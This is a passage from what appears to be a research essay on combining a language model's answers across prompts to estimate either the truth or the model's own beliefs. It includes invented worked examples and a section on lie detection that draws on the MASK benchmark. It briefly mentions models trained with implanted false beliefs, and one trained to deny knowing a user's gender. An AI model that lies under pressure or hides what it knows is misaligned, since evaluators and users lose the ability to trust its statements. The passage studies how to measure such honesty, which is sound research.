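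Each result would get one score for its accuracy against the gold labels and another for how well it predicts held-out responses, as in Smolin and Wilder's tests. The held-out responses should be of a different kind from the votes, because otherwise a bias in the question format could be mistaken for a belief. If the votes come from direct questions, for example, the held-out responses could be bets, computer code or estimates that depend on the claim.

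The plain mean is a better baseline than a typical single prompt, because averaging reduces the expected squared distance from any target. The table shows what it would mean for another aggregator to do better or worse than the mean:

| | Predicts held-out responses better | Predicts held-out responses no better |
|---|---|---|
| **More accurate** | The aggregator removed a distortion that the prompts shared, or the model didn't hold the false beliefs after all. It is a better estimate of both targets. | The aggregator moved towards the truth without getting closer to the model's credence. It is a better estimate of *Y* only. |
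| **No more accurate** | The aggregator captures the model's mistakes more faithfully. It is a better estimate of *c* only. | The aggregator improves on the mean for neither target. |

An invented example shows how large the differences could be. A model answers 200 yes-or-no questions, leaning towards the right answer on 100 and towards an implanted falsehood on the other 100. Four prompts are direct questions, and each returns the model's leaning 90% of the time. A fifth, which instructs the model to criticize the claim, returns the true answer 90% of the time. Errors are independent, and yes and no are equally common among the true answers and among the leanings.

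| Aggregator | Matches the true answer | Matches the model's leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.9% | 97.2% |
| Label model | 50.0% | 97.2% |
| Weights fitted to gold labels | 90.0% | 50.0% |

The direct prompts are right on only half of the questions, so the fitted weights for them are zero and all the weight goes to the request for criticism. The label model instead gives the request for criticism no weight, because it agrees only half the time with the four direct prompts, which agree with one another. With yes-or-no votes, rounding the mean to the nearest answer is the same as a majority vote. Researchers who looked only at accuracy would choose the fitted weights, which don't measure the model's credence.

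Several studies have carried out part of this experiment, but there may be no published study that carries out all of it. Smolin and Wilder tested an inferred belief on held-out responses, but did not implant false beliefs or compare the usual aggregators. Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs and tested them with many kinds of prompt, but they compared ways of changing beliefs rather than ways of combining answers. Mallen and colleagues scored probes on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, giving 1 to a probe that fully follows the truth and 0 to one that fully follows Bob. But they compared probes, and Bob's answers are trained outputs, which may not be beliefs.

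### Labeling data and detecting lies

The choice of target depends on the use. Someone who labels data to train a spam filter needs *Y*, so a language model's mistaken belief about a comment is an error to remove, and fitting weights to gold labels is a sensible way to remove it. The main danger is shared error, which Hossain and colleagues found even between models from different companies.

Testing whether a model lies requires *B*, which Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark takes from the model's answers to neutral questions. Smolin and Wilder note that MASK assumes the model has beliefs that researchers can elicit. Replacing the neutral answers with a more accurate estimate of the truth would make the benchmark test accuracy instead of honesty.

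Suppose a model leans towards the right answer on 80 of 100 propositions. Under pressure it contradicts its own leaning on 30, including 24 where the leaning is right and six where it is wrong. An evaluator who knows *B* counts 30 lies. An evaluator who uses *Y* counts 38 false statements, including 14 honest mistakes, and misses the six lies that happen to be true. If the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the Kansas claim stated that claim, it would be making an honest mistake, because it appears to believe the claim.

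Neutral questions can also fail to reveal a lie. The model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to deny knowing the user's gender would probably give the same denial with and without pressure, so comparing the two answers would reveal nothing. To detect the lie, the evaluator would also need to look at responses in which the model uses the information, such as the replies it writes for that user.
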